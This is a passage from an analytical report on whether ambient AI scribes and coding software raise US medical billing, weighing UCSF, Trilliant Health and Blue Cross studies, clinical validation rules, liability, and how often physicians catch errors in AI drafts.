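The best-controlled billing figures come from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million outpatient encounters with 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes and 867 did not.

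The team used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. If adopters' billing rose by 5% and non-adopters' rose by 3% over the same weeks, the estimate would be 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes trends that affect both groups, such as new payment rules or a bad flu season. The analysis also adjusted for the patient's recorded illnesses, the insurer, the length of the encounter and whether the physician billed by time.

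| Outcome | Change linked to having a scribe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per encounter | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Encounters per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims denied | No difference found | |

Weekly RVUs rose by 5.8% and encounters by 2.8%, according to UCSF. About half of the extra billing value therefore came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per patient.

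The increase per encounter is small. At 2025 office rates, moving a visit from level 3 to level 4 added 1.12 RVUs, so an average gain of 0.04 would result if one visit in 28 moved up a level and the rest stayed the same. If unfounded entries caused some of those moves, they affected a small share of UCSF's bills.

Holmgren and colleagues value the weekly gain at $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare rates. A JAMA study covered by HIT Consultant (2026) found a 1.7% rise in visits and about $167 a month in extra visit revenue per clinician, or roughly $2,000 a year. Vendors report $12,000 to $13,000, roughly four times UCSF's $3,044. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which may account for part of the gap, and vendors have an incentive to feature their most successful customers.

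Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the gains were modest because office visits are "not the moneymaker" for large health systems. Hospital stays could be more lucrative.

The unchanged denial rate is weak evidence that the AI-written notes were true, though UCSF's announcement suggests it means they met insurers' standards. Insurers usually decide from the claim, and even those that ask for the note cannot compare it with the conversation. They can also pay a claim at a lower level without denying it, and the study ended six months before Cigna began doing this automatically for many higher-level visits.

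Physicians chose whether and when to start using a scribe, so those who adopted early may have been planning to see more patients anyway. Billing in the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The researchers leave open whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

### Office visits at six health systems

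Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports much larger changes but has no comparison group. The analytics company picked six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. It used insurance claims to calculate the share of office visits billed at level 4 or 5 in each year from 2018 to 2024.

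| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant Health reports increases of 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. Every system had an increase.

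It is hard to attribute most of the increase at the six systems to scribes. The period includes the 2021 rule change, which altered how clinicians choose a visit level, and Trilliant Health places the fastest growth in scribe use in the last two years. The company's earlier research found a similar trend in physician offices generally, where level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

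Comparing 2021 with 2024 excludes the rule change itself, but not the time clinicians took to get used to it. Among established patients, the high-level share rose in every diagnosis category. For ear diseases, it rose by only about two points, from 33.1% to 35.0%. The largest increase was for "factors influencing health status", which includes check-ups and screening, where the share rose from 46.6% to 62.9%.

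That last increase is relevant to Neprash's concern that scribes may turn preventive visits into visits about a medical problem. A patient who mentions a sore knee during a free check-up could then receive an unexpected bill. But the category covers many other reasons for a visit, and Trilliant Health did not examine whether scribes contributed to the change.

Trilliant Health thinks better documentation is the likely explanation. It argues that fraud on this scale would require something like a conspiracy among vendors or physicians at unrelated health systems. This is a fair argument against deliberate fraud, but bills could also rise together without anyone intending it if several health systems use products that tend to add plausible but unfounded diagnoses.

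The company also says that insurers who suspect fraud can check the digital record that scribes create of every visit. But that record may no longer exist by the time an audit begins. Abridge, for example, deleted the Hawaiian recordings after 30 days.

### Hospital stays and the Blue Cross analysis

US hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each stay. The payment depends on the diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based mostly on the patient's main illness and treatment. Many DRGs come in tiers, and recording a complication or a second serious illness can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. One extra diagnosis can therefore raise the payment by far more than the $40 difference between two levels of office visit.

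Insurers blame AI for a recent rise in these more complex stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026), Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross Blue Shield, a federation of US health insurers. For DRGs with more than one tier, they calculated the share of stays in the complex tiers, then separated out the tenth of hospitals where this share had grown most.

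| Quarter | Complex stays, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | Complex stays, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| January–March 2023 | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| January–March 2024 | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| January–March 2025 | 59.8% | 55.4% |

Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024 among the 62 million members covered. The team attributes about a fifth of that rise to coding intensity without a matching increase in care. It estimated the cost of the shift toward complex stays by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what spending would have been if the share of those stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level.

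This calculation removes the effect of price increases, but it cannot distinguish a change in coding from a change in patients. If hospitals started treating their simpler cases as outpatients, the share of complex stays would rise even if every diagnosis were correct. Selecting the fastest-growing hospitals also guarantees a steep average increase. Some of that increase will be chance, since a hospital needed only 500 admissions in three years to be included, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a steady climb.

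The link to AI is the weakest part. The team relied on the timing, surveys of AI adoption, and press releases from vendors and hospitals, and did not compare hospitals with and without the technology. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* adds that researchers reviewed hospitals whose use of AI was public. That review cannot show how billing changed at similar hospitals without AI.

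The timing also fits poorly with AI as the main cause. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as the period before significant AI adoption. By the last quarter of 2023, the complex share in the fastest-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2%, and more than half of the total increase had occurred. The share grew by 3.7 points in the year to early 2025, compared with 5.8 points the year before. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have sped up as more hospitals adopted it. Some of these hospitals may have adopted AI early, but the report does not identify them.

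News coverage went further than the report. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) said that hospitals were increasingly billing for more complex care than they provide. The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026) reported an estimate that AI-enabled coding had raised spending by $2.3 billion ($663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients). The report does not include these estimates and says that it does not judge clinical appropriateness or providers' intent in specific cases. Its only chart review was an audit of postpartum anaemia at one hospital system, where fewer than 20% of the coded cases met clinical criteria.

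The report also covers both scribes, which write the note, and coding software, which searches the finished record for diagnoses that the hospital could bill. SmarterDx, which sells coding software, advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. When coding software finds a real diagnosis that nobody billed, the bill rises even though the scribe added nothing. The software may also find a diagnosis that the scribe invented, in which case both tools contributed to the error.

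Hospitals were also moving towards higher-paying codes long before they had either tool in its current form. The number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose by almost 20% between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, according to the inspector general of the US health department, who considered many of these stays vulnerable to inappropriate payment. A multistate study cited by Trilliant Health put the extra hospital payments from inpatient upcoding at $14.6 billion in 2019. Any estimate of AI's effect has to account for that trend, since hospitals had the same financial incentive when people did all the coding.

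### Four explanations for the same bill

A higher bill after a hospital adopts a scribe could have any of four causes, and they can occur together.

*The scribe may record work that clinicians used to leave out.* Dai and colleagues point out that busy clinicians omit long-standing conditions and understate how difficult a decision was. In the US Veterans Affairs study that used actors with hidden recorders, notes left out 455 findings that belonged in them. Trilliant Health adds that some clinicians may underbill because they fear prosecution for overbilling.

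A doctor who no longer has to type may do more, such as dealing with a second problem in the same visit or fitting in another patient. The extra encounters at UCSF are an example.

*The product may advise on codes.* Neprash describes billing tools as ubiquitous in today's scribes. A doctor might see a prompt that the visit qualifies for level 4, or that a diagnosis needs more specific wording. The advice can be right or wrong, and older record systems had similar prompts.

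*The note may contain unfounded entries.* The invented diabetes in the cough visit would raise the bill without any extra work.

To separate these causes, a researcher could ask independent coders who haven't seen the bill to assign each visit a level twice, once from a recording and once from the signed note. The table shows what the coders might find before and after a clinic adopts a scribe.

| Cause | Level the recording supports | Level the note supports | Level billed |
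|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered work | 4, then 4 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 |
| More work | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 |
| Correct coding advice | 4, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 4 |
| Wrong coding advice | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 4 |
| Unfounded entries | 3, then 3 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 |

The last column is the same in every row, so billing data alone cannot show fabrication. A study of claims can show how much bills rose and where, and with a good comparison group, it can show whether scribes contributed. Telling a recovered diagnosis from an invented one requires evidence from the visit.

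The researcher would have to compare individual visits instead of averages. If a scribe documented real work that had previously been missed in ten visits, and invented a diagnosis in ten others that had previously been overbilled by the same amount, the average gap between note and recording could look acceptable. Recordings also miss some billable work, such as silently reading an old test result, so the coders would need to check doubtful cases with the clinician and against the record system's logs.

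Clinics seldom have recordings from before they adopted a scribe. A trial could solve this by recording every visit with the patient's consent and giving clinicians the AI draft for a random half. Randomly switching the coding prompts on and off would separate their effect from that of the draft. Dai and colleagues recommend a simpler safeguard, random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, which any health system that keeps a sample of its recordings could run.

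Other records can help check the notes where no audio exists. A new prescription should lead to a pharmacy claim, and an ordered blood test to a laboratory result. If notes recorded many more new prescriptions but pharmacies filled no more than before, someone should check the notes. But patients do not always collect their medicines, so a missing claim does not prove that the doctor never wrote the prescription.

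Neprash and Paige Nong have begun what they call the first nationwide study of scribes' effects on productivity, coding intensity and total spending, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. National data would give a better estimate of cost than data from six health systems or one university, but would not alone show how much of any increase came from unfounded entries.

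### Accurate capture and automatic downcoding

Hospitals and many physicians deny that higher bills mean inflated ones. Jared Dashevsky, a physician, argues in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (2026) that doctors document what they are treating and do not naturally think in billing codes, so a scribe that captures the relevant detail makes coding more accurate. In the cough visit with the short note, for example, the doctor identified a drug's side effect and changed the treatment, and was entitled to the extra $40.

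The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in billed intensity to an ageing population, more chronic disease, revised coding guidelines and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. As evidence that patients are sicker, it reports that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

The case mix index is poor evidence that hospital patients are getting sicker. It is the average payment weight of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it rises when patients are sicker and also when hospitals code the same patients more intensively. The movement of simpler care out of hospitals is a better argument. It may also help explain why billed outpatient visit levels are rising, because a patient who was among the simplest in a hospital may be among the most complicated in a clinic.

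In a January 2026 article on the unintended consequences of using scribes for billing, Nong and Neprash focus on who pays. In the NIHCM interview, Neprash says scribes might save money if fewer clinicians burn out and leave, but thinks the scribes' billing tools could raise overall spending. The extra spending could go to valuable care, upcoding or something in between. A patient who owes 20% of the fee pays about $8 more when a visit moves from level 3 to level 4, even if the new level is correct.

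At a January 2026 workshop that PHTI held for insurers, health systems and technology companies, insurers described an immediate increase in coding intensity when providers switched on AI tools. PHTI concluded that AI was inflating medical spending. The insurers' account is testimony rather than measurement. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, and the insurers had an interest in the conclusion.

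Some insurers have responded with automatic downcoding, paying claims at a lower level than the provider billed. Dai and colleagues report that from October 2025, Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Other insurers compare a doctor's billing levels with those of peers who have similar patients and adjust the outliers.

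Downcoding limits spending, but it is an imprecise way to deal with unfounded entries. An algorithm that looks for outliers may cut the pay of a doctor who sees complicated patients and miss one whose invented diagnoses only raise their billing to the average. The AHA complains that insurers often reduce payment without reading the record, then reverse the decision on appeal. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

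The insurer's cuts may also increase the documentation pressure that prompted them. A doctor who has to prove that a visit deserved level 4 has more reason to want a full note, and a vendor can advertise notes that pass the insurer's review. Practices without a scribe could lose money from the cuts without ever having gained from the higher codes. PHTI notes that hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent.

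Insurers have also been accused of upcoding. They gain from recording more diagnoses in private Medicare plans, and the AHA cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million to settle federal upcoding allegations, and Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May over similar allegations. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million in another case. The AHA and Trilliant Health present these cases as evidence about insurers' coding and do not connect them with AI scribes.

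Medicare's latest payment rule reduces fees without changing the documentation requirements for notes. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that the conversion factor for most doctors will fall to $32.63 in 2027. If RVUs stayed the same, a level 4 visit would pay $39.48 more than a level 3 visit, a difference about a dollar smaller than in 2026. When a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, CMS will also pay 20% less for the cheaper service, though it originally proposed a 50% cut.

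Participants in PHTI's workshop generally favoured going further and adjusting prices to offset the rise in coding. Insurers could pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose levels jump suddenly, or Medicare could revalue the codes to reflect the work AI now does. The government already makes a similar cut to private Medicare plans' payments to allow for more intensive coding. Such cuts can hold down spending whatever caused the increase, but they apply equally to accurate and inaccurate notes, so a clinician who deletes an invented diagnosis still earns less than one who leaves it in.

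## Clinical validation of documented diagnoses

In clinical validation, a reviewer checks whether the patient had a documented diagnosis by comparing it with the patient's findings and treatment. If these do not seem to support the diagnosis, the reviewer asks the clinician about it. Automatic downcoding, by contrast, lowers a payment without settling whether the patient had the illness on the bill.

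This is only one of three questions that someone might ask about a diagnosis in a note:

- Was it said? The clinician must have stated the diagnosis or otherwise decided on it.
- Did the coder choose the right code for what the note says?
- Do the patient's findings support it?

| Diagnosis in the note | Did the clinician make it? | Does the code match the note? | Do the findings support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
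| High blood pressure, in the invented cough visit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type 2 diabetes, which a scribe inferred from metformin and which blood tests it could not see confirm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cough, which a coder enters as pneumonia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acute respiratory failure, in a patient who is breathing normally | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is adapted from a sample case in ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). ACDIS and AHIMA are US professional bodies for people who review and code medical records. In their example, a doctor has written "acute respiratory failure" in three notes about a patient with pneumonia. The patient is taking 12 breaths a minute without visible effort, and the blood gas results are close to normal. These findings are the only reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the doctor had said it aloud, the entry would pass an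 audit of the AI scribe, and the code would pass a coding audit.

### Why coders report diagnoses they doubt

In the US, coders assign diagnosis codes based on the clinician's statement. According to CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), in force since October, "The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient." The criteria the clinician used to make the diagnosis do not affect the code. A coder who finds conflicting statements in the record has to ask the clinician.

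*Clinical Validation*, an AHIMA practice brief (Carr, Ericson and colleagues, 2023), explains that official coding advice treats seemingly weak evidence for a diagnosis as a clinical validation issue, not a coding error. Under that advice, organisations should not automatically drop a documented diagnosis because it fails some definition. This stops a coder who has never met the patient from overruling the doctor. But Medicare also expects the record to contain evidence for every code, so a hospital can follow the coding rule and still send a bill it cannot defend.

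Pinson and Tang (2022), in *Challenges of Clinical Validation*, describe the problem as a conflict between coding guidelines and billing regulations. The profession has not resolved it. In a commentary, *AHIMA Clinical Validation practice brief (2023 update)*, Norwood objects to the AHIMA brief's paragraph instructing coders to report every documented diagnosis, but accepts the rest of the brief.

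Under the coding rule, a diagnosis that an AI scribe inferred becomes the clinician's own statement once the clinician signs the note, and the coder cannot tell it from one the clinician made. ACDIS and AHIMA are more cautious when another person wrote the note. They say a doctor's signature under a dietitian's note does not reliably show that the doctor agrees with its diagnoses, so a reviewer should ask the doctor. The same doubt applies to an AI draft that a clinician signs after a quick read.

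Hospital coders may report a diagnosis on the bill even if the record still describes it as "possible" or "probable" at discharge. Carr and colleagues warn that copying the admission note into the discharge summary can reintroduce possible diagnoses that doctors have since ruled out. In the experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, language models that repeated an unsupported diagnosis almost always kept it as a possibility. That wording preserves the uncertainty, but the diagnosis may still be billed.

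### The steps of a validation review

1. *Choose the criteria.* The hospital adopts a definition of the condition, usually from specialist guidelines. This helps its reviewers act consistently but does not bind insurers or the treating doctor. A doctor might diagnose malnutrition from a blood protein level instead of the nutrition society's criteria, for example, and the coder would still report it.
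2. *Gather the indicators.* These include test results, vital signs, treatments, and notes by nurses and therapists. Carr and colleagues suggest asking whether other clinicians with the same evidence would reach the same diagnosis. Treatment is not essential, because an additional hospital diagnosis can also qualify if it required evaluation, tests, a longer stay or extra monitoring.
3. *Query the clinician.* The reviewer lists the indicators, says where each one appears in the record, and offers a choice of answers. In the respiratory case, the doctor can rule out the failure, confirm it with more evidence, or give another explanation.
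4. *Record the outcome.* The answer goes into the record. If the doctor confirms the diagnosis, they add the supporting evidence. If they rule it out, the record should show that, and the coder leaves it off the claim. An answer that still conflicts with the findings may need to go to a medical reviewer.

A query must not lead the clinician towards an answer. ACDIS/AHIMA prohibit any mention of payment or quality scores, and any bold type or highlighting that favours one option. The reviewer writes "heart rate of 120" rather than "tachycardia", because the label would interpret the finding. The record must support at least one option, and the clinician must be able to give a different answer. A yes-or-no query cannot introduce a new diagnosis. Staff may not keep sending similar queries to change an unwelcome answer.

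Most queries aim to add a diagnosis or make one more specific, while a validation query may remove one. When payment increases with severity, a hospital has an immediate financial reason to send more of the first kind, although removing a poorly supported diagnosis can prevent a later dispute.

Validation is also less reliable when an AI scribe wrote the note, because the reviewer checks the diagnosis against a chart that the scribe partly wrote. If the scribe fabricates both "acute respiratory failure" and "laboured breathing", the false finding supports the false diagnosis. Laboratory and monitor results are better evidence because the scribe did not produce them.

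Many scribe users work in clinics, where this kind of review is less common. Carr and colleagues say that outpatient reviews typically do not meet the definition of clinical validation. In clinics, insurers mostly dispute whether a diagnosis belonged on the claim or whether the service was necessary. The 2026 query rules cover outpatient care, but they govern how a reviewer asks a question and do not ensure that anyone asks it.

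### Postpartum anaemia

The Blue Cross analysis of hospital bills uses acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia as a test case for the third question. This condition is a shortage of red blood cells or haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, after heavy bleeding. Recording it can move a maternity stay into a higher-paying tier. Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals coded it with how often mothers received a blood transfusion.

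| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coded, hospitals where this coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia coded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Coding tripled in the first group, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The team estimates that this diagnosis added $22 million in spending over the study's three years, though the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's own article gives the same sum for a single year.

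The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so roughly the first half of their increase only brought them level. Keisha Downes, a hospital revenue executive, argues that hospitals used to under-record how ill their patients were (Gale, 2026, *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*). This fits the first half of the increase but is a weaker explanation for the second half, which took these hospitals well above the rest.

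Transfusion is a poor test of whether a mother has anaemia. *Selective Postoperative Hemoglobin Testing After Cesarean Delivery* (Donahue, Laux and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,061 caesareans in North Carolina. Average haemoglobin fell from 11.7 grams per decilitre (g/dL) before the operation to 9.4 afterwards, but only 5.6% of the women received blood. Doctors can treat milder cases with iron, and a trial covered by Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) compared intravenous and oral iron in mothers with haemoglobin between 7.0 and 9.9 g/dL. *Utility of Routine Hemoglobin Assessment Following Vaginal Delivery* (Fujiwara, Siu and Yamasato, 2026) reported that among 11,180 vaginal births with normal blood loss, 0.7% of mothers received intravenous iron and 0.2% received blood.

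Cheryl Ericson, a co-author of the AHIMA brief, makes a similar argument in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. She points out that the first treatments for severe bleeding after birth are fluids and drugs that make the womb contract, and that requiring a transfusion contradicts the coding guidelines. But she agrees that some consulting companies have pushed the limits of this diagnosis and that some hospitals may over-report it. She would not send a query about it based on routine blood counts alone.

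Low haemoglobin does not establish the diagnosis either. ACOG, the US professional body for obstetricians, names iron deficiency and acute blood loss as the two most common causes of anaemia in pregnancy and after birth. A woman who was already iron deficient can be anaemic after delivery without having bled heavily.

More mothers may also be bleeding heavily. *Beyond ICD Codes and Quantitative Blood Loss* (Stanwyck, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from falls in haemoglobin that heavy bleeding continued to increase at one hospital between 2016 and 2025. But a general increase would not explain why anaemia coding tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at the others.

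The audit in the Blue Cross report is better evidence about the diagnoses because it included a review of the charts. One Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers in complex coding. The system had coded this anaemia in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria.

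If the audited cases were typical of those coded in 2024, fewer than 4.7% of all maternity admissions (20% of 23.5%) would have met the criteria. By the insurer's standard, most of the increase would then be unsupported diagnoses.

Wennberg and colleagues do not give the criteria for the insurer's audit or the number of charts reviewed, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result. The insurer also did not report applying the same criteria to a hospital with ordinary coding growth. Hospitals in the slower-growing group coded the anaemia in about 8% of maternity admissions, and some of those diagnoses might also have failed the criteria. The audit is a good reason to investigate this hospital system, but it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

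It also says little about AI scribes, because the report does not say whether the audited system used one or who first wrote the diagnosis. An obstetrician may have written it every time, and the entries would then pass the first question and fail only the third. Coding software, or human coders following a consultant's advice, could also have picked up low haemoglobin from the laboratory results without a scribe.

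Besides hospitals whose use of AI was public, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association points to others that "followed the same patterns we see in known AI adopters". Those patterns cannot show that a hospital used AI, because the analysis was supposed to establish how AI affects billing. The association also describes one facility whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the state, but a single facility that the association chose as an example is weak evidence. Even so, the ACDIS trade news item *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* presents the anaemia finding under a headline about scribes.

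### When insurers and hospitals use different criteria

The choice of threshold can decide whether a diagnosis passes clinical validation. Reyes Lizaola, in *Screening performance of quantitative blood loss for postpartum anemia*, studied 769 women who were not anaemic before giving birth. Afterwards, 169 of them (22.0%) had haemoglobin below 10 g/dL, but only four (0.5%) were below 8. If a hospital diagnosed anaemia below 10 g/dL and an insurer required a level below 8, the insurer would reject 165 of the 169 diagnoses even though it accepted the blood test results.

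Diagnoses of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, cause similar disputes. A sample query by Carr and colleagues describes a patient with possible pneumonia, a heart rate of 91 and 22 breaths a minute. An older definition of sepsis requires an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a heart rate above 90 or more than 20 breaths a minute. The patient meets that definition if the pneumonia is confirmed. A newer definition, published in 2016, requires the infection to have caused organ dysfunction, which the findings in the query do not establish. A hospital and an insurer could therefore reach opposite conclusions by correctly applying different definitions.

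A failed validation does not always mean that the diagnosis was false. According to HealthLeaders, insurers may deny claims because the diagnosis does not meet their own criteria. *Clinical Validation* (2019), an earlier edition of the AHIMA brief, already described insurers as limiting their definitions of various conditions. By contrast, Medicare's 2021 contract with its recovery auditors, who look for overpayments, prohibits them from doing clinical validation, although Medicare had defined the practice for them in 2011.

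Carr and colleagues advise hospitals to negotiate contracts that require insurers to follow the coding guidelines. Ericson argues in RACmonitor that hospitals often lack the power to insist, because insurers can change their policies by giving notice, and a hospital that refuses may have to leave the insurer's network.

Differences in definitions do not explain every diagnosis that fails validation. A patient with normal breathing and nearly normal blood gases would be hard to fit under any usual definition of acute respiratory failure. An audit could separate such cases from those that depend on the definition chosen by publishing its criteria and reporting how many diagnoses fail under every definition in common use.

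### Software that suggests diagnoses

ACDIS and AHIMA apply the same rules to queries from software as to queries from people. A message counts as a query if it gives a clinician a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific patient, even if it is labeled an alert or a nudge. A pop-up that suggests heart failure must therefore cite findings from the record, allow a different answer and not mention payment. If the clinician rejects the suggestion, staff may not send a manual query just to reverse the answer.

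The organisation remains responsible for every automated query, and it should audit queries regularly if nobody reviews them before they reach clinicians. The guidance warns that a tool's training data or settings may favour payment over accuracy, and it advises buyers not to assume that a vendor's product complies.

Software can also search years of old records quickly, but the guidance prohibits searching them for diagnoses to add unless something in the current visit prompts the search. A drug on the patient's current list could justify looking for the reason she takes it, but raising her risk score is not a valid reason to search.

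Reviewers still have to check what the software finds. Carr and colleagues warn that it may react to a key phrase and miss a contradictory examination finding in the same note.

The rules are harder to apply when an AI scribe writes a diagnosis directly into its draft. For example, it might add "type 2 diabetes" because the patient takes metformin. The draft is arguably a query under the broad definition, since it presents a diagnosis for the clinician to accept. But it gives no evidence or alternatives, and the clinician can accept the diagnosis by doing nothing. ACDIS/AHIMA say that a query should not fill in its own answer, which is close to what this draft does, but they have no separate rule for scribes' drafts. A safer design would leave the diagnosis out, point to the metformin, and ask the clinician what condition it treats.

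### Liability for a signed but unsupported diagnosis

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against false bills to US government programmes. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An honest mistake does not meet that standard, though the provider still has to return the overpayment. The Act does not ordinarily cover bills to private insurers, such as those in the Blue Cross maternity analysis.

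A clinician who signs a note adopts any unsupported diagnosis in it as their own statement, but liability also depends on what people knew. A doctor who overlooks one invented diagnosis has probably made a mistake. If a health system's audits showed that a scribe regularly added unsupported diagnoses and it kept billing for them, it would be in a much weaker position and could not easily blame the software. The AHA accepts that providers who use AI scribes still have a legal duty to ensure appropriate coding.

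Validation queries may become evidence in such a dispute, because they record what the hospital asked and how the doctor answered. ACDIS and AHIMA, two professional bodies whose guidance is not legally binding, say that a doctor's answer is not, on its own, evidence of fraud. A real disagreement over criteria would also make it harder to prove that anyone knowingly submitted a false claim.

The recent cases the AHA cites are against insurers. Aetna settled allegations of upcoding under the False Claims Act. The Massachusetts suit accuses UnitedHealthcare of defrauding the state's Medicaid programme of $100 million. Because Aetna settled, its case does not show how a court would treat a diagnosis that software drafted and a clinician signed without checking.

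## Clinician review and automated checking

Clinical validation starts after a clinician has signed the note. Before that, the clinician is supposed to read the draft, which is the usual reassurance about AI scribes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, examined 74 official documents that bear on scribes, 13 of which address them directly. The guidance written for scribes treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard, but the documents do not define what help a clinician needs to detect invented or missing content in the note for a particular visit. Atiku recommends that future guidance set a standard for a reasonable check and protect time for it.

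The clinician who signs a note is responsible for it, but there is limited evidence on how many errors clinicians remove before signing.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In 2025, Joshua Biro's team, which also tested two commercial scribes, published a study of how many errors physicians caught in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, not in clinical notes. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave a generic answer about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

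In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the errors in AI-generated drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four errors. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

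Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro's team suggests that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, clinicians may read a scribe's drafts less carefully as the product improves, and miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

A clinician who checks a scribe's draft has just seen the patient, which should make some errors easier to catch. A doctor who told a patient to rest an ankle will probably notice an instruction to take aspirin. Memory is less useful for checking a list of 12 symptoms that the patient supposedly denied, especially at the end of a full clinic. The study included only four errors and no clinical notes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often clinicians catch errors in scribes' drafts. A direct test would be to plant errors in drafts of the clinicians'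 own visits.

Detection rates are higher on other tasks. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from radiology reports, where the damaged sentence is a clue.

### What light editing shows

Taylor and colleagues report that physicians at the University of California, Davis, changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI drafts and left 143 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. As in the Hawaiian pilot, light editing could mean that the drafts were accurate or that physicians read them hurriedly.

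*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomised controlled trial, reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians who used AI. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI did not harm documentation, but the trial could not confirm that the change differed from the one in the comparison group. Even a reliable fall could mean either that the notes needed fewer corrections or that physicians checked them less carefully.

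The percentage of words changed is also a poor measure of accuracy because it counts stylistic edits and factual corrections alike. In a 400-word note, the Davis median amounts to about 36 words, all of which could be stylistic edits. Correcting "has diabetes" to "no diabetes" changes one word, or 0.25% of the note.

The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 drafts with editing data. The two sets of drafts may not overlap, but these specialists evidently rewrote a good deal of text for reasons other than the errors the survey covered.

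The content of the edits is more informative. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, some of which fell into more than one category.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
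| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
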